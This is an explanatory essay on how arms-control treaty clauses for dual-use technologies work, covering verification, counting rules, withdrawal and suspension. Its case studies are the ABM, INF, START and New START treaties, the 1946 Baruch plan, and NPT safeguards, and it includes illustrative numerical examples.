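# Treaty Clauses for Dangerous Dual-Use Technologies: How They Are Meant to Work and How They Have Worked

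## What a treaty on a dual-use technology has to do

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses, or both beneficial and catastrophic ones. States agreed to limit such technologies even before the nuclear age. Between the world wars, the great powers capped their construction of capital ships, the largest warships of the time. In 1946 the United States went much further and proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage every atomic activity that could lead to a bomb. The Soviet Union refused. Narrower treaties followed on nuclear arsenals, nuclear tests, biological and chemical weapons, and the industrial chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Much of the difficulty with these treaties comes from the fact that each forbids or caps some uses of a technology and leaves other uses alone.

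Uranium enrichment is the usual nuclear example of a dual-use technology. Natural uranium is less than one per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise the share to between three and five per cent for most power reactors, and the same kind of machine can raise it to about ninety per cent for a bomb. The overlap is greater in biology. A laboratory that grows anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine has the organism, fermenter and trained staff that a weapons programme would need, and the two may differ only in quantity and purpose.

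Official definitions follow the same division. Harris (2016), in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, compares two of them. The European Commission's definition concerns the item and covers goods with both civil and military uses. The definition that the US National Academy of Sciences published for biology in 2004 concerns the user, and depends on whether people use a technology for human betterment or misuse it for bioterrorism. This second kind is awkward for anyone drafting a treaty, because inspectors can count centrifuges but have no similar way to check intentions.

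One of the two harms at issue is a catastrophe that could end or cripple civilisation, such as a general nuclear war or the release of a pathogen that nobody can contain. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) describes how two superpowers once had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons between them, enough to destroy the world. Harris writes that the effects of biological weapons could in some circumstances rival those of nuclear weapons. Nobody knows how much of civilisation would survive either event.

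The other harm is an arms race or a crisis between great powers. Arms races are expensive. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) puts the cost of the world's militaries in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, about 2.2 per cent of world production. Races can also cause the war they were supposed to deter. A government that expects its rival to have a decisive weapon next year has a reason to attack this year, and the rival, knowing this, has a reason to hide its programme and speed it up.

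A measure that reduces one harm may worsen the other. Very small arsenals would do less damage in a war, but they are also easier to destroy in a surprise attack, which makes a crisis more dangerous. Governments also want to constrain their rivals more than themselves. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims, disarmament, stability and advantage, and argues that the successful agreements served several of them at once, because there was no solid consensus on which aim mattered.

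### From negotiation to withdrawal

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules for making and leaving treaties. Many of these rules apply only where a treaty has no rule of its own, so drafters have a wide choice.

Negotiators first settle the text, including the treaty's substantive clauses. At an international conference, two thirds of the states present and voting can adopt the text, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Outside such a conference, every state that took part in the drafting must consent. A scope clause defines what the treaty forbids, caps or permits. For a dual-use technology, it often has to restrict some activities of a working industry while permitting others.

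Verification clauses govern how each party judges whether the others are keeping their obligations. They may require declarations, which are formal reports of the sites, materials or activities the treaty covers, and may allow inspections. Some provide for managed access, meaning inspection under rules that let the host protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. Parties also rely on national technical means, meaning a state's own monitoring of other parties from outside, using satellites, seismic stations and signals intelligence.

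Enforcement clauses set out what follows a violation, which can range from a meeting of the parties to sanctions. Some provide for snapback, in which suspended sanctions return unless a decision stops them. If a treaty has no enforcement clause, the Vienna Convention's default rule on material breach applies. The other parties may unanimously suspend or end the treaty, and any one of them may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes the position of every party. A secret weapons programme would often meet that test. However, this remedy is poor because it frees the other parties to arm as well.

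Signature comes next. If the treaty also requires ratification, signing does not yet bind the signatory to its terms. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, signing expresses willingness to continue the process and obliges the signatory in the meantime to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A signatory can end this duty by making clear that it will not join.

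A state ratifies a treaty when it accepts the treaty as binding, commonly after a vote in its legislature. It becomes a party once the treaty is in force for it. Other states are non-parties, and the treaty creates no obligations for them without their consent. This is a serious gap when the technology is dangerous, because one non-party may be enough to cause the harm the treaty is meant to prevent. Drafters therefore encourage states to join by offering parties money, technology or security promises, or by limiting trade with non-parties.

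The entry-into-force clause sets which states, or how many, must ratify before the treaty binds anyone. Examples in the United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a handbook for drafters, range from two states for a 1956 convention against slavery to sixty for the statute of the International Criminal Court. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases needed 55 parties, including industrialised states that accounted for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. A weighted condition like Kyoto's keeps a treaty from taking effect without the states that matter most. The handbook notes that such a condition also normally delays entry into force. It gives bargaining power to any state large enough to hold up the rest.

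Technology keeps changing after a treaty takes effect, and adjustment clauses let the parties change the rules with it. Ordinary amendment works poorly for this because an amendment usually binds only the parties that accept it, so two sets of rules may operate under one treaty. The UN Charter avoids this split by making an amendment binding on all members once two thirds of them, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, have ratified it. The Kyoto Protocol has a lighter procedure for new technical annexes. They bind every party after six months except those that refuse in writing, so a busy or indifferent government does not delay them.

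Duration clauses set how long the obligations last. Some treaties have no end date, and others contain a sunset, a date on which a limit or the whole agreement ends unless the parties renew it. A sunset can win over a government that would reject a permanent limit, but it also lets a rival wait for the limit to expire.

Finally, the withdrawal clause states how a party may leave and how much notice it must give. The 1997 convention against anti-personnel mines requires six months' notice and a full explanation, and a party that is at war when the six months expire must stay until the war ends. If a treaty has no such clause, a party may leave only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. North Korea tried to leave such a treaty in 1997, when it announced its withdrawal from the International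 Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The UN Secretary-General, who has custody of the covenant, replied that withdrawal did not appear possible unless every other party agreed. The United Nations handbook lists more than a dozen governments that also objected.

### Detection and disclosure

Dual use causes the most trouble in verification, where it creates two problems. The detection problem is the difficulty of telling forbidden from permitted activity. The disclosure problem is the risk that inspection reveals secrets beyond the treaty's scope. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) makes this distinction, building on the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman had described.

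Detection is easy for a battleship, which looks nothing like a freighter, and hard for an armed drone that shares its frame and factory with a civilian model. Detection also depends on whether the civilian and military versions come off the same production line, whether their owners deploy them differently, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. It depends, too, on which activity the treaty bans. A ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs concerns a small number of large, slow plants. If the treaty banned only assembling the material into weapons, inspectors would have to search many military bases for a small, quick job that resembles ordinary explosives testing.

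How much an inspection discloses depends on what else the inspector sees. A nuclear programme tends to be separate from the rest of a country's forces, so a visit reveals fairly little about tanks or aircraft. A visit to a drone factory reveals more, because the same components go into many other military and commercial machines. The kind of state also matters. Where the army runs the plants and the government controls the press, almost any visit will expose something the rulers want hidden. Better instruments do not necessarily help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that small satellites and artificial intelligence can improve the monitoring of an agreement and, with the same information, improve espionage.

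An invented example, in arbitrary units, shows how the two problems combine. Suppose a state gains 4 if it cheats undetected and loses 6 if it is caught. With a chance of detection *p*, the expected gain from cheating is 4(1 − *p*) − 6*p*, or 4 − 10*p*. The state therefore does better by complying once *p* exceeds 4/(4 + 6) = 0.4.

Suppose also that the treaty is worth 2 to each party before subtracting the harm from inspection. Inspectors work at an intensity *m* between 0 and 1. They detect cheating with probability *m* if military use is easy to distinguish from civilian use, and *m*/2 if it is not. To reach the threshold of 0.4, they need an intensity of 0.4 in an easy case and 0.8 in a hard one. Inspection also exposes each party's secrets, which lowers the treaty's value to that party by 2*m* for a technology confined to a few uses and by 4*m* for one found everywhere.

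| | Confined to a few uses | Found everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to distinguish (*m* = 0.4) | costs 0.8, leaves 1.2 | costs 1.6, leaves 0.4 |
| Military use hard to distinguish (*m* = 0.8) | costs 1.6, leaves 0.4 | costs 3.2, leaves −1.2 |

Only the treaty in the bottom right-hand corner fails, because it has both problems. A treaty can survive either problem alone, but the two together outweigh its benefits.

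Several kinds of clauses could have helped that failed treaty. If enforcement raised the penalty for cheating from 6 to 16, the threshold would fall to 4/20 = 0.2, inspectors could work at half the intensity, and the cost would drop to 1.6. Managed access that halved the leakage of secrets without hindering the inspectors would save the same amount. Incentives that doubled the value of membership to 4 would cover the full cost of 3.2. But if weak enforcement reduced the penalty to 3, the threshold would rise to 4/7, or about 0.57. Inspection of a hard-to-distinguish technology can detect at most half of all cheating, so no amount of access would then be enough, even if access cost nothing.

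The most doubtful assumption is that the treaty is worth the same to both sides. A state that expects to win the race may prefer racing to signing a treaty. A commentary in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, makes this point about AI agreements. Some earlier arms-control treaties rested partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, but a race that might end in a lasting monopoly may not give states a comparable reason for restraint. The example also treats the exposure of secrets as a simple loss, while Coe and Vaynman see a worse danger in the inspecting state using what it learns to attack.

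### Compliance, effectiveness and who joins

A decade without nuclear war looks the same whether a treaty prevented a war or none was coming, so we have to judge the treaty by the weapons built, inspections held, violations found, and states that joined or left. Each of these can be read in more than one way. Robert Rosner, in his preface to the volume that Harris edited, calls it remarkable that major violations of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, have remained so few. A low number of known violations may mean that the parties are honest, that inspection is poor, or that most members never wanted the bomb. Even a withdrawal may show that the treaty was constraining the state that left, since a government has little reason to leave a treaty that does not constrain it.

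Compliance is behaviour that matches a treaty's rules, and effectiveness is the change in behaviour that the rules cause. A landlocked state that signs a ban on submarines will comply perfectly, but the ban will have no effect on it. Some scholars had found that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement, and concluded that enforcement hardly mattered. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) mostly accepted the finding but rejected the conclusion. They argued that states often comply because they write treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. A good compliance record under mild rules therefore does not show how states would behave under demanding ones.

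A related distortion is the selection effect, which arises when the states that join a treaty would have behaved well anyway. Suppose eight of ten states don't want a weapon and join a ban on it, while the other two stay out and build it. The eight would have gone without the weapon even if there were no treaty, but comparing parties with non-parties makes the treaty look very effective. The same comparison can also understate a treaty's effect. If a ban makes a weapon disreputable everywhere, non-parties may give it up too, and the treaty will seem to have done nothing.

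The same difficulty arises with individual clauses. Governments accept intrusive inspection most readily when they have little to hide, and they insist on it when they trust each other least. Treaties with strong inspection may therefore have better or worse records than other treaties for reasons unrelated to the inspections. Cases in which a state wanted what the treaty banned, became subject to a particular clause and then changed course are more persuasive evidence, especially if documents from the time link the change to the clause.

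## US–Soviet and US–Russian nuclear treaties: counting rules and on-site inspection

The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the weapons that their treaties limited, and each had thousands of them, so the selection effect is less of a worry here. The four most important treaties, none of which is still in force, are the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) of 1991 and New START of 2010. Russia took on the Soviet obligations after 1991. Over those four decades, the two sides went from watching each other by satellite to counting warheads at each other's bases.

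### Satellites, factory gates and short-notice visits

The *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (1972) limited missile defences because if one side could shoot down incoming missiles, the other would build more to get through. Each side could keep two sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow. The United States chose a missile field near Grand Forks, North Dakota, and shut the site down in 1976, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

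A large radar that warns of an attack can also help to guide interceptors, and satellite photographs cannot show which use is intended. The treaty's drafters therefore allowed each side to build new early-warning radars only along the edge of its territory and facing outward, where they would be badly placed to defend the interior. In 1983 the United States found a large Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. Soviet officials defended it for years, then conceded in 1989 that it broke the treaty and agreed to take it down. Under a ban on radars "intended for" missile defence, the United States would have had to argue about the radar's purpose rather than its location.

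The treaty also protected the satellites. Each party promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or deliberately conceal things from them. The treaty provided for no inspections. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) recounts that SALT I, an interim agreement on offensive missiles from the same talks, and its successor SALT II, which the United States never ratified, relied on the same means. Satellites were good enough to verify SALT I's main rule, which barred both sides from starting to build new land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles, because silos are large and don't move.

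The INF Treaty required both sides to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the launchers, within three years of its entry into force, according to the US State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987). Eliminating a whole class of missiles makes verification easier in one respect, because after the deadline a single missile proves a violation and nobody has to count the rest. But many of these missiles travelled on trucks, and a satellite could lose track of them. The two governments therefore exchanged lists of their missile bases and support sites. Inspectors checked the lists, watched the destruction and could return at short notice.

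The Soviet plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals, needed permanent monitoring because it had assembled both the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The two looked much alike from outside. From July 1988, up to 30 American inspectors lived outside the gates and checked what came out. Soviet inspectors did the same at Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made stages of the American Pershing II. Inspectors on both sides examined every departing vehicle that was long enough to hold a banned missile, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. The length test was useful because it limited what the host had to reveal, since inspectors could ignore small vehicles and did not need to see the production line.

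START I limited weapons that both sides meant to keep, so counting had to continue for as long as the treaty was in force. It allowed each side 1,600 deployed long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. Its inspection protocol was 74 pages long and covered opening declarations, counting rules and gate monitoring at missile plants. Mayhew and colleagues call it by far the most detailed verification regime up to that time.

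The *New START Treaty* of 2010 lowered the limits and simplified the procedures. Each side could deploy up to 700 missiles and bombers and 1,550 warheads, and could have up to 800 launchers and bombers in all, deployed or not. Both sides entered their forces in a shared database and notified each other of changes. "Type One" inspections at missile, submarine and bomber bases checked the declared number of weapons, including the warheads on individual missiles. "Type Two" inspections checked weapons that were not deployed and confirmed that a party had converted or destroyed what it had removed from the list. The treaty dropped START I's permanent factory monitors and allowed fewer inspections a year.

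### Why the treaties count missiles

A nuclear warhead is small enough to hide in almost any bunker, unlike a missile silo, submarine or bomber. Negotiators therefore limited the larger objects and used a rule to calculate how many warheads they counted as. START I assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, so nobody had to open a nose cone to get the total. It attributed ten warheads to each of the fifty American Peacekeeper missiles, which together counted as 500 toward the US limit.

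New START replaced this rule for missiles with an actual count of re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. This was more accurate, but it made the treaty more dependent on inspection, since satellites cannot show what is inside a missile. In a simple form of managed access, hosts could cover the cones so that inspectors could count them without learning their design.

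New START kept a generous attribution rule for bombers, counting each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, whatever it could carry. Kristensen and colleagues' annual survey of American forces, which appears in Russian as Topwar's *Ядерный арсенал США, 2026 год* (2026), estimated that in February 2026 the United States had about 1,370 warheads on ballistic missiles and about 300 weapons at bomber bases. American planners had allowed for 60 deployed nuclear bombers under the treaty. A B-52H can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles and a B-2 up to 16 bombs, so 16 weapons per aircraft is a cautious estimate of capacity.

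| How to count the bombers' weapons | Bomber warheads | Total with 1,370 on missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons loaded on an ordinary day | 0 | 1,370 |
| New START's rule, one per bomber | 60 | 1,430 |
| Weapons stored at bomber bases | 300 | 1,670 |
| Capacity, at 16 per bomber | 960 | 2,330 |

The same force is 120 below the limit of 1,550 under the treaty's rule, but 120 above it if we count the weapons stored at the bases. There were reasons for the rule. American bombers are normally kept unloaded, so counting only the weapons on board would have given zero. Counting the weapons each bomber could carry would have pushed both sides to scrap bombers and keep missiles. There was a case for favouring bombers, because they take hours to arrive and can turn back, which makes them less useful for a surprise attack.

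None of these treaties limited warheads in storage, so a party could keep to every limit and still be able to add many warheads to its missiles fairly quickly. The same survey puts the American reserve at about 1,930 warheads.

### The record while the treaties lasted

The INF Treaty has the clearest results. The State Department's International Information Programs lists 2,692 missiles destroyed, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet. They included 654 SS-20s and 234 Pershing IIs, modern weapons that the two countries had recently paid for and deployed. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the last Pershing II was destroyed on 6 May 1991 and the last SS-20 on 12 May, within the deadline.

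Both sides reduced their arsenals to New START's limits, and inspections ran for about nine years until the pandemic stopped them in 2020. According to an ABC News report, which the radio station WHEE carried as *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*, Washington accused Russia of breaking the inspection rules but never of exceeding the limits. President Trump has since said the treaty was being "grossly violated".

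Each of these treaties also had a joint commission where officials from both sides dealt with compliance questions. The ABM Treaty's commission, for example, had to agree on procedures for dismantling weapons. A study of these commissions by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2019) found that they had resolved numerous technical issues, and that a technical solution sometimes made it easier to settle a more serious dispute. This worked best when both parties wanted to avoid a political quarrel. The successes are hard to assess because outsiders can learn little about complaints settled in private.

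### Four endings

| Treaty | Duration | Notice to leave | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM | Unlimited | Six months | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| INF | Unlimited | Six months | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| START I | 15 years | Six months | Expired in December 2009 |
| New START | 10 years, plus at most 5 | Three months | Expired in February 2026 |

The ABM Treaty let a party leave if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, and the party leaving was the only judge of that. President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect exactly six months later, as Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* records. The clause worked as written, giving Russia warning but no means of objecting. Russia then announced that it would no longer be bound by START II, a 1993 treaty on further cuts that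 had never taken effect. The ABM Treaty's unlimited duration had kept it in force for thirty years, but did not stop the United States from leaving when it wanted to build what the treaty forbade.

The INF Treaty failed because of disputes over compliance. Its inspections ended on 31 May 2001, but the ban continued (*INF Treaty Inspection Regime Successfully Concluded*, Disarmament Diplomacy, 2001). From at least 2013 the United States complained that Russia was breaking the treaty, and it eventually identified the weapon as a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia denied that the missile's range exceeded 500 kilometres and made counter-charges, including that American interceptor launchers in Romania could also fire banned cruise missiles. Both disputes concerned capabilities that are hard to judge from outside, and by then neither side had any right to inspect.

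The commission did not help resolve the dispute. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* describes a November meeting at which both sides raised their concerns and made no progress, and a second meeting in December 2017. The United States left the treaty in 2019. Mayhew and colleagues conclude that parties should take such disputes to the commission early and, where possible, in confidence, because a public accusation soon becomes fixed policy. This advice is sensible, but it would have saved the treaty only if Russia had been willing to give up the missile. Longer inspection rights might not have been enough either, because the old inspections covered sites on agreed lists and a new missile could have been somewhere else.

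New START had a withdrawal clause but no provision for suspension, and in February 2023 Russia suspended its participation anyway. President Putin said Russia could not admit American inspectors to its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). He promised to keep to the treaty's limits. A month later a senior Russian diplomat said Moscow had stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces, as Isachenkov (2023) reported in *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*. The United States then held back its own data.

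The two governments disagreed about whether the suspension was legal. *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* (Fella, Mayhew and Selezneva, 2025) explains that Washington regarded it as a violation because the treaty did not provide for suspension, while Moscow relied on the Vienna Convention's general rules. Whoever was right, the suspension let Russia keep the numerical limits, which also bound the United States, and drop the inspections, which it disliked, without facing the political consequences of leaving the treaty. To prevent this, a treaty needs a rule on suspension as well as one on withdrawal.

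The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without either party withdrawing. Its text allowed ten years and an extension of no more than five, and the parties agreed to the full five years in 2021. A government that wants to leave a treaty of unlimited duration has to give notice and state its reasons. When a treaty has a fixed end date, a reluctant government can end the limits by doing nothing, because keeping them requires a new agreement between the parties.

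### After February 2026

Russia had tried to avoid the gap by offering, in September 2025, to observe New START's limits for another year, without the monitoring, if the United States did the same. Trump told a reporter that the offer sounded like a good idea, but the United States never formally answered. By January 2026 Trump was content to let the treaty lapse and wanted other countries in any new agreement. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms-control official, argued that the old limits ignored China's build-up and Russia's short-range nuclear weapons, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). China replied that its arsenal was far too small to join such talks. Russia said that if China joined, Britain and France should too.

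American and Russian officials met in Abu Dhabi the week New START expired. They agreed to restore high-level military contacts and, according to Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026), agreed that new talks should start quickly. In their podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Neither government published such a deal.

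The talks did not take place. In July Russia's envoy in Geneva blamed Washington for the lapse, telling Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet, that the United States had declared itself ready to use its "breakaway nuclear capability". He apparently meant the stored warheads that the United States could load onto missiles. On 5 August, six months after the treaty expired, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) quoted a source saying that there was no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in further proposals.

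Trump, Putin and China's President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they set no date for the dialogue and did not mention treaty negotiations. Reagan and Gorbachev first agreed on the same sentence in 1985, at a summit that Fella and colleagues say helped lead to the INF Treaty. But the five main nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine the following month.

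The military signs so far are modest. In March 2026 the United States test-launched a Minuteman III, its land-based intercontinental missile, with two unarmed re-entry vehicles, as Defense Daily's *Two Re-Entry Vehicles Featured In Latest Minuteman III Test, AFGSC Says* reported. A single test does not show that the United States has deployed more warheads. Some analysts want it to, and the Atlantic Council's *Why US strategic nuclear forces must expand after New START* (2026) argues for about 2,400 deployed American warheads. Others reply that the United States already has enough, or that expansion would set off an arms race. The United States and Russia no longer owe each other any data, so outsiders can only estimate whether either has exceeded New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads.

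### Did the limits change anything?

A sceptic can say that these treaties merely recorded what both sides wanted anyway. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's general point about undemanding treaties applies easily to New START. A State Department fact sheet, *Central Warhead and Delivery Vehicle Limits of the New START Treaty*, says the treaty's warhead limit is 74 per cent below START I's and 30 per cent below that of the 2002 Moscow Treaty, which New START replaced. The first comparison is loose because START I and New START counted warheads differently, and the second uses the top of the Moscow Treaty's range of 1,700 to 2,200 warheads. New Paradigms Forum's *The "New START" Agreement* points out that a country already near the bottom of that range would have to remove only about 150 warheads, or less than nine per cent, and that the bomber rule might let it avoid even that cut.

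Events after 2023 also give the sceptic some support. Both sides apparently stayed within the limits for three more years without inspections or data exchange. Each could have loaded stored warheads onto its missiles much faster than it could have built new missiles, so neither seems to have wanted to exceed the limits.

The usual reply is that the value lay in the information. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told ABC News that its "whole value" was predictability, though she also thought the binding limits had restrained any Russian build-up. She has an obvious interest in defending her own treaty, but we can check the reasoning with an invented case. Suppose a country has 400 missiles, each with one warhead and room for three. A rival that cannot look inside may feel it must plan for 1,200 warheads, 800 more than exist. If it builds more warheads to match,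 the first country will see a threat and respond.

Now suppose inspectors open ten missiles, chosen at random, and find one warhead in each. If a quarter of the force secretly carried three, the chance of ten clean results would be 0.75 to the tenth power, or about 6 per cent. The rival can therefore be fairly confident that there are fewer than 200 hidden warheads, and its worst case falls from 1,200 to about 600. The inspections gave the rival a reason not to build hundreds of warheads, even though the limit did not force the first country to remove any. This example shows how the mechanism could work. Proving that it did work would require planning documents showing that a government cut a programme because of what its inspectors had found.

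The sceptic who says "wanted anyway" also overlooks that each side may want a limit only if the other keeps it. In that case the treaty matters even though neither side dislikes its terms. The INF Treaty is the best example. The Soviet Union had not scrapped its SS-20s on its own, but it destroyed them once it had a treaty that also eliminated American missiles and let Soviet inspectors watch.

The ABM Treaty may have been easy for the United States to keep at first, as it closed its one permitted site within four years, but keeping it became harder. Fella and colleagues credit the treaty with guiding American missile-defence policy for more than two decades. Soon after withdrawing, the United States broke ground on a new missile-defence test site, which suggests that the treaty had been holding it back.

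## The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: the bargain, safeguards and the right to leave

The American and Soviet treaties limited two states that already had nuclear weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 covers almost every state. It lets five keep their nuclear weapons for the time being and prohibits the others from acquiring any. Governments turned to this unequal arrangement after failing in 1946 to agree on the same rules for every state.

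### The plan that failed in 1946

In March 1946 a board of consultants to the US State Department, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, produced the Acheson-Lilienthal report on the control of atomic energy. Mayhew and colleagues quote its warning that if governments ran their own atomic industries, inspection alone would "not be an adequate safeguard". The board had encountered the detection problem. Inspectors have to work out what a government is doing at an enrichment plant it is allowed to own. If only an international authority may own such plants, inspectors only have to find any others, because their existence is a violation.

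The report relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the American proposal, kept international ownership or management of the dangerous facilities but added penalties for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the control system was working.

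Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first sign a ban on making and using atomic weapons, then destroy their stocks within three months of it taking effect, and work out controls afterwards. The veto would stay. An essay on the online forum LessWrong, *you need to know about the baruch plan*, describes the Soviet complaint that the Soviet Union would have had to admit intrusive inspectors in return for a "pinky promise" that the Americans would disarm later.

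The reason for the quarrel is clearer if we ask what each side would have had if the deal had collapsed halfway.

| Order | The United States | The Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Control first (American plan) | Its bombs, and whatever inspectors had learned about Soviet territory | No bombs, and a programme it had opened up or handed over |
| Ban first (Soviet plan) | No bombs, but the plants and knowledge to make more | Possibly a secret programme that nobody had inspected |

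In 1946, the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed an order of steps that left the other with more of the risk. Only the United States had bombs, so the Soviet Union had little to give up at the same time. Forty years later, the INF Treaty could divide the risk because both sides had missiles, which they destroyed over the same period.

The commission approved the American plan at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that such radical schemes can win broad support. But that support was of little use without the Soviet Union, the one state about to build a bomb. A different sequence might not have saved the plan, because Stalin had begun a crash programme in August 1945 and may never have meant to give it up. Negotiations continued until the first Soviet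 test in 1949.

### What the parties exchange

In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an agency that would spread civilian nuclear technology and guard against its misuse. That agency, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), opened in 1957. Governments kept their own reactors and enrichment plants and the IAEA inspected them, an arrangement the Acheson-Lilienthal report had called inadequate.

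The NPT, which took effect in 1970, requires most of its parties to accept this kind of inspection. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, so India, Pakistan and Israel, which have never joined, would have to give up their weapons to do so.

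Under Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear-weapon state make them. Under Article II, the other parties promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them. Article III requires these parties to accept IAEA safeguards, the agency's system of accounting and inspection, on all nuclear material in peaceful use. It also forbids every party to export nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material will be under safeguards.

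In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. The treaty doesn't ban enrichment or the separation of plutonium from spent reactor fuel. A party can therefore come fairly close to a weapon without breaking any rule, as long as it declares the work and its purpose is peaceful.

Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline or numerical targets, and no inspectors check compliance. A state that renounced nuclear weapons in 1970 thus accepted inspection now in exchange for disarmament later, roughly the terms the Soviet Union had refused in 1946.

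The non-nuclear states did get some leverage. Article VIII provides for a conference every five years to review how the treaty is working. The treaty also had an original term of 25 years, after which the parties would decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, which removed the danger of a lapse like New START's but also meant that the non-nuclear states could no longer threaten to let the treaty expire.

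It is uncertain whether the disarmament promise has helped to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and 12,241 in January 2025, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures reported in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Most of the cuts came from the end of the Cold War and the bilateral treaties. Scheinman (2021), in *Crossing the Nonproliferation-Disarmament Divide*, concedes that there is little evidence linking disarmament steps to particular non-proliferation results. This is unsurprising because a government that fears its neighbour has little reason to care whether Washington has 5,000 warheads or 10,000. The promise seems to matter more when the nuclear powers ask other states for new commitments. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy, for example, said that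 the country would accept no further restrictions under the NPT until the nuclear powers had made progress on disarmament.

### How safeguards work

A non-nuclear-weapon state concludes a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It then declares its nuclear material and sends design information for each plant to the agency, so that inspectors know where material enters, leaves and might collect. After that, it reports every significant change in its stock.

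The agency checks these reports by material accounting, which resembles an audit. It divides the plants into areas and calculates, for each area and period,

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kilograms of plutonium, receives 250 and ships 230. It should have 420 left. If the operator measures 418, two kilograms are unaccounted for. Someone may have taken them, but they may also be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly wrong. Measurement errors tend to be larger in bigger plants. In one that handles 8,000 kilograms a year, an error of one per cent amounts to 80 kilograms, enough for several bombs.

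Inspectors therefore need seals and cameras as well as accounting. If the seal on a container is unbroken, they can rely on the previous measurement of its contents. A camera above a pool of spent fuel records whether anyone moved the fuel between visits. Mayhew and colleagues note that safeguards used such instruments well before arms-control treaties did, and suggest that safeguards developed first because civilian plants are less sensitive than military bases.

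Finally, inspectors visit to compare the operator's books with the state's reports, count containers, weigh and measure a sample of them, and send some material to a laboratory. How often they visit depends on two standards. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough for a state to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The timeliness goal is how soon the agency aims to detect that such a quantity is missing.

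| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium separated from spent fuel | 8 kg | One month |
| Fresh uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
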